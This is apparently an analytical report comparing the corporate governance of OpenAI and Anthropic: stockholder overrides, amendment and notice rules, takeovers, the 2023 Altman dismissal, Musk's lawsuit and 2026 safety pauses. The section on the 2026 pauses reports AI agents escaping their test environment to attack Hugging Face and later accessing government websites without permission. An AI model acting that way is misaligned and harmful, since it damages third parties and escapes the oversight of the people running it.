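Investors' best chance of overruling the foundation is a two-thirds stockholder vote, which can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain. If the foundation votes a 26% stake against removal, investors need about 90% of the remaining stock. If new investment has reduced that stake to 20%, they need about 83%.

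If investors succeed and the company's board has nine members, they could remove three directors in a year, and the foundation would choose the replacements. Investors could do the same the following year and still not gain a seat.

This puts real pressure on directors, but it doesn't let stockholders overrule the foundation. They can't use it to take away the foundation's power to appoint directors or choose who exercises that power. They also can't use it to reverse a decision by the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release.

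### A check on captured trustees, or a hole in the protection

One argument for letting stockholders overrule the foundation or the trust is that the foundation's directors and the trustees pick their own colleagues. If they became careless, or began using the company for a political cause that had little to do with AI, an override might be the only lawful way for outsiders to stop them.

Investors can still press for what they want without a formal override. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors had no right to replace the nonprofit's board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff pressed for Altman's return instead. He returned within days, and two of the three directors TIME counts as having dismissed him resigned. A formal vote with a high threshold would have taken longer and required the campaigners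 to show how many stockholders agreed. It could also have given the directors time to explain themselves, which might have changed some minds.

Anthropic's customers and investors asked that same weekend whether a similar crisis could happen there. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim but that she could imagine something similar happening at Anthropic. Her answer seems more realistic. The failsafe gives angry investors a legitimate procedure, but they could still threaten to withdraw money or business while they waited for a vote.

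The Harvard paper's comparison with Ben & Jerry's supports the case for an exit. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. The two sides later fought in court over that authority, and neither could vote the other out. An AI company might face the same kind of deadlock with far more at stake, and that might leave nobody able to make urgent safety decisions until it ended.

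The case against an override is that stockholders are most likely to use it when the guardian is doing its job. Trustees who try to stop a very profitable model, for example, might provoke a vote immediately. Stein-Perlman's point about deterrence applies here too. Trustees who expect to lose may accept a weaker safety condition to keep their powers for a later dispute, and they may do the same again when that dispute comes. Outsiders would not see this happening, because the trust would appear to get on well with the company.

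Who can use the override matters as much as its size. If outside investors held it, they could in principle use it against trustees who had become too friendly with management, as well as against trustees who had become reckless. For instance, investors might object if trustees repeatedly ignored evidence that executives were hiding a serious security problem. If the override needs the founders' support, it can be used only against trustees the founders disagree with, because the founders have no reason to remove trustees who never challenge them.

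Anthropic could defend this by arguing, with some justification, that the founders care more about its mission than investors do. The founders left OpenAI together and have pledged most of their wealth to charity, and they could block investors who wanted to abolish the trust to increase profits. But the company created the trust to provide oversight that didn't depend on the founders' good intentions. The trust has little to correct if the founders are as committed as Anthropic believes, and if their commitment weakens, they will be best placed to overrule the trust when it should be restraining them.

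Litigation might slow executives who vote to remove their own overseer. The Legal 500 says that in Delaware today "any step that touches a founder's control gets a lawsuit". That warning is about founders who add to their voting power, but a vote to remove an overseer would be at least as tempting a target. The lawsuit might fail, though, and could take longer than the release of the disputed model.

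OpenAI has avoided this problem by giving neither investors nor managers a vote that can cancel the foundation's power. If the foundation's directors neglected the mission, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court. But because the chief executive sits on the foundation's board and most of its directors also help run the company, managers have less need of an override, and investors who want a sympathetic foundation may already have one.

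Anthropic could let stockholders keep the power to overrule the trust without leaving the founders in control of that vote. The 2024 certificate excluded the trust's own votes when stockholders voted on the trust's powers, and a new rule could also exclude the Class F share and the founders' personal stock. Outside stockholders would then have to reach a high threshold by themselves. A waiting period of several months, starting with a public statement from the trustees, would make it harder to use the vote to force through a single release.

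## How each certificate can be amended and control given up

Stockholders need an override only when the foundation or the trust opposes them. If OpenAI's foundation agrees, the company can change its mission, sell itself or end the foundation's control of its board. Anthropic's trustees can also agree to changes, but they share more of these decisions with the founders. Anthropic's board will also change automatically once most of the founders have left.

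### Six actions that need the foundation's approval

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the foundation's prior written approval for six actions, for as long as the foundation holds its Class N stock:

1. Amending the company's corporate governance guidelines.
2. Amending the article of its certificate that states the mission.
3. Agreeing to or completing a sale of the company or of its material assets.
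4. Issuing more Class N stock.
5. Creating or issuing any other share that votes on directors, apart from some Class B stock.
6. Changing the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder's rights.

The rule on sales covers a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which investment contracts usually define as a merger or sale that gives new owners most of a company. The rule also covers sales of material assets, so OpenAI couldn't avoid it by selling the ChatGPT business and keeping the parent company. The foundation must approve a sale before the company signs the agreement.

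The rule on new voting shares could affect a public offering. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed paperwork to go public (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*), and it may list as early as 2027 (Financial Express, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*). The exceptions for Class B let the company authorize more of that stock and issue it in acquisitions, but they don't mention selling it to the public. If Class B stock ever votes on directors, as the wording suggests, OpenAI would need the foundation's approval to offer it on an exchange.

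OpenAI's rule on changes to its certificate covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Delaware courts have treated mergers and amendments as separate procedures, so a class of stock that can veto an amendment can't necessarily veto a merger that has the same effect. Without that wording, OpenAI might have been able to merge into a new company whose certificate had no Class N stock.

The list does not include borrowing, long contracts for computing power or sales of stock with no vote on directors. These can limit a company's choices almost as much as a change of owner. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres has a strong reason to keep releasing products, whoever appoints its directors.

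The larger weakness is that the two boards overlap. The consent requirement protects the foundation's powers from investors, but it gives less protection against a proposal supported by the nine directors who probably serve on both boards. For some changes, the foundation also has to notify an outsider in advance.

### The 21 days' notice to California

The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

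- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the mission in the company's certificate;
- an amendment that ends the foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or otherwise materially reduces its Class N rights;
- a move of either organization's headquarters out of California.

This list is narrower than the list of actions that need the foundation's approval. The foundation could approve weaker governance guidelines or the sale of a valuable business without telling California, unless the sale amounted to a change of control. New voting shares would require notice only if they affected the foundation's own rights enough, though shares that helped elect the board almost certainly would.

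The notice must include every material fact the attorney general needs to evaluate the change. Under the memorandum, a notice that leaves any out counts as not filed, and the 21 days don't begin. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a weekend counts from the next business day. The attorney general can ask for more information and hire experts to review the transaction, and the foundation must pay the reasonable cost. This helps because a state office that supervises thousands of charities is unlikely to have specialists in valuing AI companies.

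However, the memorandum doesn't let the attorney general veto a change. No clause makes the foundation wait for a favourable answer, although one refers to the cost of "making the determination", which sounds like an approval process. The foundation can consent once the 21 days have passed. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade it to reconsider or ask a court to intervene, and three weeks is a short time to prepare a case about a company worth around a trillion dollars.

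Neither side has to publish the notice, so the campaigners who followed the 2025 restructuring might not hear about a proposal until the foundation had approved it. Publishing a summary when the 21 days begin would give them time to comment.

The foundation must give this notice only to California. Delaware's attorney general set her own conditions, which protect the same right to appoint the board. She also represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries under Delaware law, so she could challenge a transaction whether or not California had received notice.

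### How the foundation could give up control

The foundation holds both an ordinary stake and Class N stock in OpenAI. It could sell the whole ordinary stake and still appoint every director through the Class N stock. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar, Bracy (2026) presents this as a risk that investors should know about before OpenAI lists. Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. The coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks and to pause or set conditions on the offering until it does.

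Investors may reasonably worry about a board appointed by a body with no money at stake. Selling the stake would help the mission by removing the foundation's financial reason to favour risky growth, which would bring it closer to the position of Anthropic's trustees. But the foundation would also lose the votes that make it hard for other investors to reach the two-thirds needed to remove directors.

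Giving up the Class N stock would be far more serious, and the memorandum leaves that decision, "if ever", to the foundation's board. If an ordinary majority is enough, six of the eleven directors could approve it. They would have to show that giving up the stock served the mission, because their legal duties are to the nonprofit and its public beneficiaries. They could not give away something so valuable, but they might argue that selling it for a large sum and spending the money on grants would do more good than keeping it.

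Surrendering the stock would end the foundation's six approval rights as well as its right to appoint directors. The notices to California about the mission and changes of control depend on the foundation's consent, so they would lose most of their purpose once the company no longer needed that consent. The company would still owe the Safety and Security Committee its contractual approval right, but the foundation would no longer appoint the company's board.

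California would probably receive notice of the surrender itself, because surrender would change who controls the company. But the notice rule applies when the foundation is "consenting" to a change of control, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the foundation does something different when it gives up its own stock. That argument is weak, but the parties could remove the doubt by adding surrender to the list.

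The foundation's control may be more likely to change through negotiation than to be given up outright. One expert told Fortune in June 2026 that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI can't cancel the California memorandum on its own, but a future attorney general could agree to weaker terms, and the memorandum doesn't require a public hearing first.

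### Changing Anthropic's mission and the trust's powers

Anthropic has already changed its mission once. Its first certificate, from 2021, committed it to develop advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found that later versions, among the certificates Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware, refer instead to the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic kept this purpose in its October 2026 prospectus. Both phrases are so broad that the change probably had little legal effect, but it shows that a company can rewrite its public purpose without attracting much attention.

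Another change would normally need a board resolution and the support of at least four founders. On a full board, the trust's four directors could block the resolution. If the founders and enough of those directors agreed, outside investors couldn't stop the change unless the certificate set a higher threshold.

An amendment that cut the trust's seats from four to three would also need the trust's consent under Delaware's default rule, unless stockholders used the failsafe. The trustees could agree, perhaps in return for more say over safety.

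Anthropic made its largest recent change to voting power without reducing the trust's seats. The Legal 500 compared drafts of the prospectus and found no founder share in the first. Anthropic added one, the Class F share, in a later draft, while it was still private. The Legal 500 approves of this timing and points out that Cloudflare's founders are in court because they tried to add similar control seven years after their company listed.

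A share like this at OpenAI would have needed the foundation's written approval because the share votes on directors. The foundation would also have had to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice, since the share would have ended the foundation's sole right to appoint the board. Anthropic didn't have to give any attorney general such notice before it gave seven executives half the general vote.

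### If the Class T share leaves the trust

HeadTopics reports that the trust can't sell the Class T share. KSL, which carried Reuters' account of the filing, reports that Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the share disappears or passes to someone not bound by the mission. Both can be true, because a ban on sales does not necessarily prevent a transfer to another trust, a change imposed through the failsafe, or a conversion into ordinary stock. The trust could apparently choose to convert the share under the 2024 certificate.

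Anthropic says these provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Some flexibility is useful because a court might find a defect in the trust agreement, or the trustees might want to move the share to a better-designed body. If the trust failed and the share could not be moved, there might be nobody able to elect a majority of the board.

The same flexibility could let the share reach someone with different aims. If it did, according to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit. This would protect against a holder who wanted the board to ignore the mission completely. But those provisions include the ordinary balancing duty, so a new holder could elect four directors who almost always favoured revenue.

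The company and certain long-standing stockholders could challenge a voluntary transfer that didn't serve the trust's purpose, but both might prefer the new holder, particularly if it promised to interfere less.

### When most of the founders have left

The Class F share ends only after fewer than three founders remain eligible, which thezvi expects to happen well after Anthropic thinks AI progress will have transformed the world. If so, the rules for a company without its founders may take effect too late to influence its most important decisions.

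The founders might also try to extend their control before it ended, but they would again need the board to propose the amendment. Public investors would probably also sue, as Cloudflare's experience suggests.

When the share does end, Anthropic's board will move to staggered three-year terms, presumably in groups of two, two and three directors.

Dividing the board into classes with staggered terms would not give anyone else a majority while the trust held its Class T share, because the trust would still fill four seats. But stockholders normally need cause to remove directors with staggered terms, so the certificate would have to preserve the trust's freedom to replace its own directors without cause. The prospectus describes a general authority to elect and remove them, which suggests that the certificate does preserve it.

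The staggered terms would protect the company more if the Class T share were also eliminated. Ordinary stockholders would then elect all seven directors. A buyer with most of the votes could replace at most three directors at the first annual meeting and could not gain a majority until the second. That delay might give the old board enough time to find another buyer or alert regulators. It would also protect a bad board from justified criticism for at least a year.

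### The changes side by side

The table covers changes made through the normal procedure. Where Anthropic's certificate might require a larger stockholder vote, the table lists only the groups that would have to agree.

| Change | OpenAI: whose consent | OpenAI: which officials must hear first | Anthropic: whose consent | Anthropic: which officials must hear first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission wording | The company's board, its stockholders and the foundation | California, 21 days before the foundation consents | The board and the general stockholders | None |
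| Right to elect directors | The company's board, its stockholders and the foundation | California, 21 days before the foundation consents | The board, the general stockholders and the trust | None |
| Sale of the company | The company's board, its stockholders and the foundation | California, 21 days before the foundation consents; federal antitrust agencies before completion | The board and the general stockholders | Federal antitrust agencies before completion |
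| New voting shares | The company's board and the foundation, with exceptions for Class B; stockholders if the certificate must change | California, if the shares materially reduce the foundation's rights | The board; the general stockholders if the certificate must change | None |
| Surrender of special shares | The foundation's board | California, probably, as a change of control | The trustees, if the trust agreement and certificate allow it | None |

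As a listed company, Anthropic must send stockholders a public statement before they vote, which partly makes up for the missing notices. But by then the board has already approved the proposal, and the founders can settle most votes by themselves. The statement also wouldn't cover a surrender of control that the trustees could complete without a stockholder vote.

### A buyer for the whole company

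Bracy's article suggests OpenAI could be worth up to $1 trillion. At that value, a buyer offering 50% more than the market price for the whole company would offer $1.5 trillion. If the foundation still held 26%, its stake would be worth $390 billion, or $130 billion more than at the market price.

A buyer could not gain control of OpenAI by purchasing shares from investors, because even owning all of those shares would give it no right to appoint a director. The foundation would have to approve the sale and also give up its Class N stock.

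The foundation would have to send California a complete notice, wait 21 days and then approve the deal before the company could sign it. The buyer would have to keep its offer open for those three weeks, during which a rival bidder might appear or the news might leak. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sell control for cash must generally seek the best price. PBC directors can also consider how the buyer would use the technology, and the foundation's directors must put the mission first.

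Those directors would have to weigh an extra $130 billion, which could pay for a great deal of medical research, against the foundation's power to appoint the people who decide how OpenAI builds its models. Kolter and Christiano could object but could not block the sale by themselves. California could hire experts, question the price and ask a court to delay the sale. A lawsuit might make the buyer withdraw even if the state eventually lost.

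A buyer of Anthropic would face a different set of people than a buyer of OpenAI. At a 50% premium to the offer price, the outstanding stock would cost roughly $1.65 trillion. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports the company's warning that its structure could make it more difficult to carry out an unwanted merger or tender offer, a public bid to buy shares directly from holders.

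Buying out Google and Amazon would not change this. Together they held about 3.7 billion non-voting shares after the offering, Financial Express reports. Those shares would generally convert to voting Class A stock if an unaffiliated buyer acquired them, but the Class F share would gain enough votes to keep the founders at 50.1%.

The buyer would therefore need approval from the board and at least four founders. On a full board, the trust's four directors could reject a merger four to three if they voted together. If one of them supported it, the merger would pass four to three. The founders' votes alone could then make up the stockholder majority, unless the certificate requires more.

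The trustees would have little time to respond. The 2024 certificate required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a transfer of stock carrying at least half of the voting power. If the new certificate keeps that rule, the trustees could probably remove a director who supported the sale, but they would struggle to find a good replacement in time. Without a replacement, the board would be tied three to three. Dario Amodei could break the tie in favour of the sale if he kept his casting vote after the listing and the board decided that he had no conflict of interest.

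A merger's effect on the Class T share would also depend on Anthropic's certificate. OpenAI's certificate protects against mergers. If Anthropic's protects the trust's rights only against amendments, a merger might cancel the share without the trustees' agreement. That would be a serious gap in a structure meant to survive commercial pressure.

The Anthropic founders' shares were worth about $20 billion each at the offer price, so a 50% premium would bring each founder another $10 billion, although they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The trustees would gain nothing, and the directors they choose would have a say in the decision. At OpenAI, the foundation would be both the seller with the most to gain and the guardian of the mission. OpenAI's advantage is the notice to California, which would involve someone with no share of the proceeds before the company had signed anything.

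### Who outside could enforce these rules

California's attorney general can go to court over the memorandum, and regular meetings give the office a chance to spot problems before it receives formal notice. Members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The office's decision not to oppose the recapitalization depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told it, so a false statement could give it grounds to reopen the matter. Bracy and Aguilar report that the office confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in response to a public records request, but they don't describe the investigation's subject.

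Investors and members of the public are not parties to the memorandum and would probably have to persuade an attorney general to act.

At Anthropic, the company and some of its stockholders can enforce the trust agreement and the balancing duty. The SEC could act if Anthropic misled investors about the trust, but it has no power to protect the mission. It would have no reason to object if Anthropic fully disclosed that the trustees had transferred the Class T share to a less demanding holder.

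## OpenAI's nonprofit control under commercial pressure, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, most of the pressure on OpenAI's nonprofit has come from employees, investors and business partners, who had no vote over it but could stop supplying labour, money or computing power. A certificate of incorporation cannot force them to continue.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Its legal position was stronger than the foundation's is now, because the nonprofit wholly owned the entity that managed the for-profit arm and its directors could control the business without having to persuade or replace a second board. Under the arm's operating agreement, which bound every investor and employee, the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation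 to generate a profit", as Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted it in a letter to the attorneys general. An independent review later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Altman's supporters did not need a vote on the board to press for his return. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, and almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held rights to its intellectual property, except for any future AGI. If it had also hired the staff, it could have rebuilt much of OpenAI outside the nonprofit's control.

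This left the directors with little to gain by holding out. A board that puts its mission first might reasonably let its company collapse rather than take back a chief executive it doesn't trust. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work without the nonprofit's supervision, and the directors would have kept all their legal rights over a company with almost no employees.

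The directors also made the revolt easier to organize. They gave staff and investors very little explanation and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Many employees also had money at stake because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Their legal powers still gave them some influence over the settlement, since nobody could replace them without their agreement. Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat, and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

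Critics see the episode as proof that the nonprofit's control was nominal. OpenAI can point to the review, which blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker. If the review was right, the directors lost a dispute about a person, and the episode did not show whether they could have stopped a dangerous product. Staff might have divided more evenly over a safety question. Employees can also accept a halted release much more easily than the loss of a popular chief executive, so the foundation's safety committee could probably use its power without provoking a walkout.

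### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors added to the pressure in October 2024, when they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured within two years. The nonprofit controlled the company, so its directors had agreed to a penalty for keeping the existing structure.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which a public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The table compares that plan with the arrangements before and after it, and follows Not For Private Gain's assessment of the outcome.

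| | Before the recapitalization | December 2024 plan | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority stockholder's rights | Appoints the company's board and can halt releases on safety grounds |
| Priority of the mission | Above profit in every decision | At best, balanced against profit | Above profit on safety and security only |
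| Attorneys general's reach | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | The nonprofit's powers and 20 conditions |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26% and a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI, and help it | In the OpenAI Charter | Not mentioned | In the Charter, but not in the company's certificate |

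Former employees, law professors and charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to reconsider part of it. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by its rival Elon Musk. Special voting rights now protect OpenAI's mission.

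On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a possible step in the right direction but said OpenAI had not explained what "control" meant. Reporting at the time suggested that the company had not decided whether the nonprofit would be able to dismiss directors.

The campaign's more important objection was that the nonprofit's power to elect directors would not be enough. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit first, their successors would face the same facts and the same balancing duty, and might have to make the same decision. The letter therefore asked the attorneys general to require a certificate that put the mission first. It also asked them to give the nonprofit strong powers, including the power to dismiss executives, or to provide some other way to enforce the mission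 from outside.

The attorneys general secured the mission-first rule only for safety and security decisions, and the foundation did not gain the power to dismiss executives. The nonprofit also lost its claim to profits above the cap and its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. Not For Private Gain judged the result contrary to the charitable mission but substantially better than the December plan.

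The nonprofit's charitable status helped produce this result. It required OpenAI to compensate the nonprofit for whatever the nonprofit gave up, and it gave the attorneys general authority to intervene.

The nonprofit's directors contributed less, at least in public. The nonprofit was still in charge when OpenAI announced the December plan, so they had the authority to reject it. The two attorneys general imposed most of the safeguards in the final version, and the OpenAI Foundation acknowledges that their year of reviews "helped strengthen the governance framework". The directors deserve some credit for changing course, and Not For Private Gain described them as responsive to outside concerns.

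Investors seem to have cared more about ending the profit cap than about ending nonprofit control. The recapitalization removed the cap but left the foundation with the right to appoint the whole board, and OpenAI has continued to raise money. The December plan may therefore have offered investors more than they needed.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns the competing developer xAI, argued in court that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose and that Microsoft had helped. He sought $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

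On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, explains that the first question on the verdict form was whether the time limit had expired. Because the jurors answered yes, they had to skip the question of whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict two days later.

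The decision therefore neither approved nor condemned OpenAI's move into business. Musk's side said it intended to appeal and asked for a separate final judgment so it could appeal immediately. As of Mondaq's account, the court had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal.

The rest of the case concerns competition. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors and making exclusive deals on technology and computing power. The judge doubted these claims because the industry has "fierce competition", but allowed the parties to argue them further. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business. The judge appointed a mediator in July to try to settle the whole dispute.

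Musk's defeat makes the attorneys general more important. He had donated to OpenAI and could afford years of litigation, but he did not get a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. A smaller donor would be unlikely to get further. The foundation's powers over the company did not affect the outcome, because the claims concerned OpenAI's past conduct.

### Evidence that the safety committee has acted

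The trial produced the best public evidence of how the foundation uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He added that the committee's requests for more data before its final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical, counted this as compliance with the condition that the committee be able to halt releases.

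The testimony does not settle how strong the committee is. In the passages the campaign quotes, Kolter did not identify the models or the reasons for the delays. He testified in May 2026, so the two requests came before that summer's crises, and they could predate the recapitalization because the committee has existed since 2024. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked for delays they were willing to accept.

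Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit at the same trial as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about who employs safety researchers, and he was right about that. But the campaign reasonably objected that he had left out the foundation's responsibility for overseeing safety under the agreements with the states. By early September, the campaign had found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help with that oversight, and the foundation had no chief executive.

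### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI's most serious failure so far happened in July 2026, during testing before a release. AI agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

Staff had missed chances to prevent it. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the safety committee heard about either event. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have helped much, because the agents were still in testing. The committee also oversees model development,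 but it can use that authority only if someone tells it what is happening.

OpenAI then slowed its work several times. The table lists the main steps and what the published accounts attribute to the foundation.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Who announced or explained it | Published role of the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The company | The committee would oversee the investigation |
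| 7 August | Slowed development of Astra because of its hacking abilities | The company, which also informed the White House | None |
| By 18 August | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold | The company | None |
| Late September | Paused training of its most advanced models | The company | None |
| 28 September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | None |

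The August slowdown followed the company's own Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause and the new safeguards in detail but does not mention the foundation or its committee. Among those safeguards, monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

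The September pause came after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. Days later, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not reliably avoid unauthorized behaviour. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) also described the delay as the company's decision.

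OpenAI presents these pauses as restraint that sets it back. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on 30 November, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, saying the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They called for shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind. The disadvantage is plausible, since pausing training delays later models.

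The Not For Private Gain campaign noted that OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the "Critical" level, but classified Astra as Critical before doing so. The company was therefore choosing safeguards for its most dangerous model as problems arose. The campaign credited OpenAI with recognizing this, but argued that a framework revised after a serious incident was not serving its purpose.

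Management had several reasons to slow down even without instruction from the foundation. The Hugging Face attack had exposed the company to lawsuits and regulators, and other developers were also calling for a slower pace. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 Astra decision a day before industry leaders were due to meet President Trump. The pauses may still have been sincere, but these pressures make it harder to credit them to the nonprofit's control.

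The committee may still have influenced the decisions privately. The public learned about its two earlier delay requests only because Kolter testified under oath, so the lack of public reports about its role in the later pauses is weak evidence that it did nothing. Managers may also have acted early because they expected the committee to object. According to the public record, managers made and explained the 2026 decisions, and the committee's part in them is unknown.

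The foundation's clearest public act after the attack was to appoint Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee on 9 September. It said that its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review published a year after the agreements with the states, judged that the appointment met the minimum requirement but not its intent, and suggested that it might be a public relations move during the uproar over safety. The timing looks reactive, but Christiano had publicly doubted that the industry was doing enough to reduce the risks, so he was an odd choice if the company wanted only to reassure people.

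The two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, are less clearly independent. Not For Private Gain found that the companies they run are significant enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Each could favour a fast release schedule even if he owned no OpenAI shares.

OpenAI could settle much of the uncertainty in the annual public report on its mission that the agreement with California requires. The campaign asked OpenAI to state when the committee had used its powers, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, and how much staff and money it had. These details would reveal little that competitors could use.

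### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic had announced a similar step on 1 June. According to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*, OpenAI announced the filing to pre-empt a leak and had not decided on timing.

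In August, chief financial officer Sarah Friar told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. This was later than the 2026 listing Friar had left open, but still within her 2027 timeline.

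OpenAI's financial position has since become more difficult. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected, and it reduced the targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), a Turkish summary of American press reports, adds that it had secured only $11 billion by early December. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target for the quarter. OpenAI was on course to spend $45 billion more in cash this year than it took in.

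On 3 December, Brockman reminded employees in a memo that a public company would face closer scrutiny of its business results, and told them that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. Management also asked them to favour near-term revenue over attracting more users. The foundation has no special say over such instructions, because they concern ordinary business priorities. But safety research often takes longer than six months to produce results, so if employees apply the same test to it, the instruction could create a safety problem without the matter reaching the committee.

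The foundation has its own financial reason to do what investors want. Not For Private Gain put the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September, and the cut of about 11% in OpenAI's target valuation would reduce a stake of that size by more than $20 billion. The directors also know that OpenAI needs new investors, who can decline to buy. Investors could use this to put pressure on the foundation in 2027, much as employees and partners defeated the nonprofit's directors in 2023 by threatening to leave.

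The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by NTV, largely blamed the stalled revenue on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, a newer model that OpenAI did release, so the stall doesn't prove that caution reduced revenue. People inside the company may well still connect the slower autumn with the September pause, which could make the next pause harder to secure.

Bracy and her co-author say OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the foundation's special shares and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. The committee's rights are less certain to survive, because they depend partly on a contract that OpenAI has not published. The prospectus would be a natural place to publish it, since investors will also want to know who can stop the company from selling its next model.

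## Anthropic's trust under commercial pressure, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has had no public crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023, so the evidence about its trust comes from board appointments, a rewritten safety policy, a fight with the US government and a stock market listing. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to deal mainly with extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

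By that standard, the trustees were right to stay out of pricing and product plans, but several decisions in 2026 were plainly big enough to involve them.

### Slow appointments to the board

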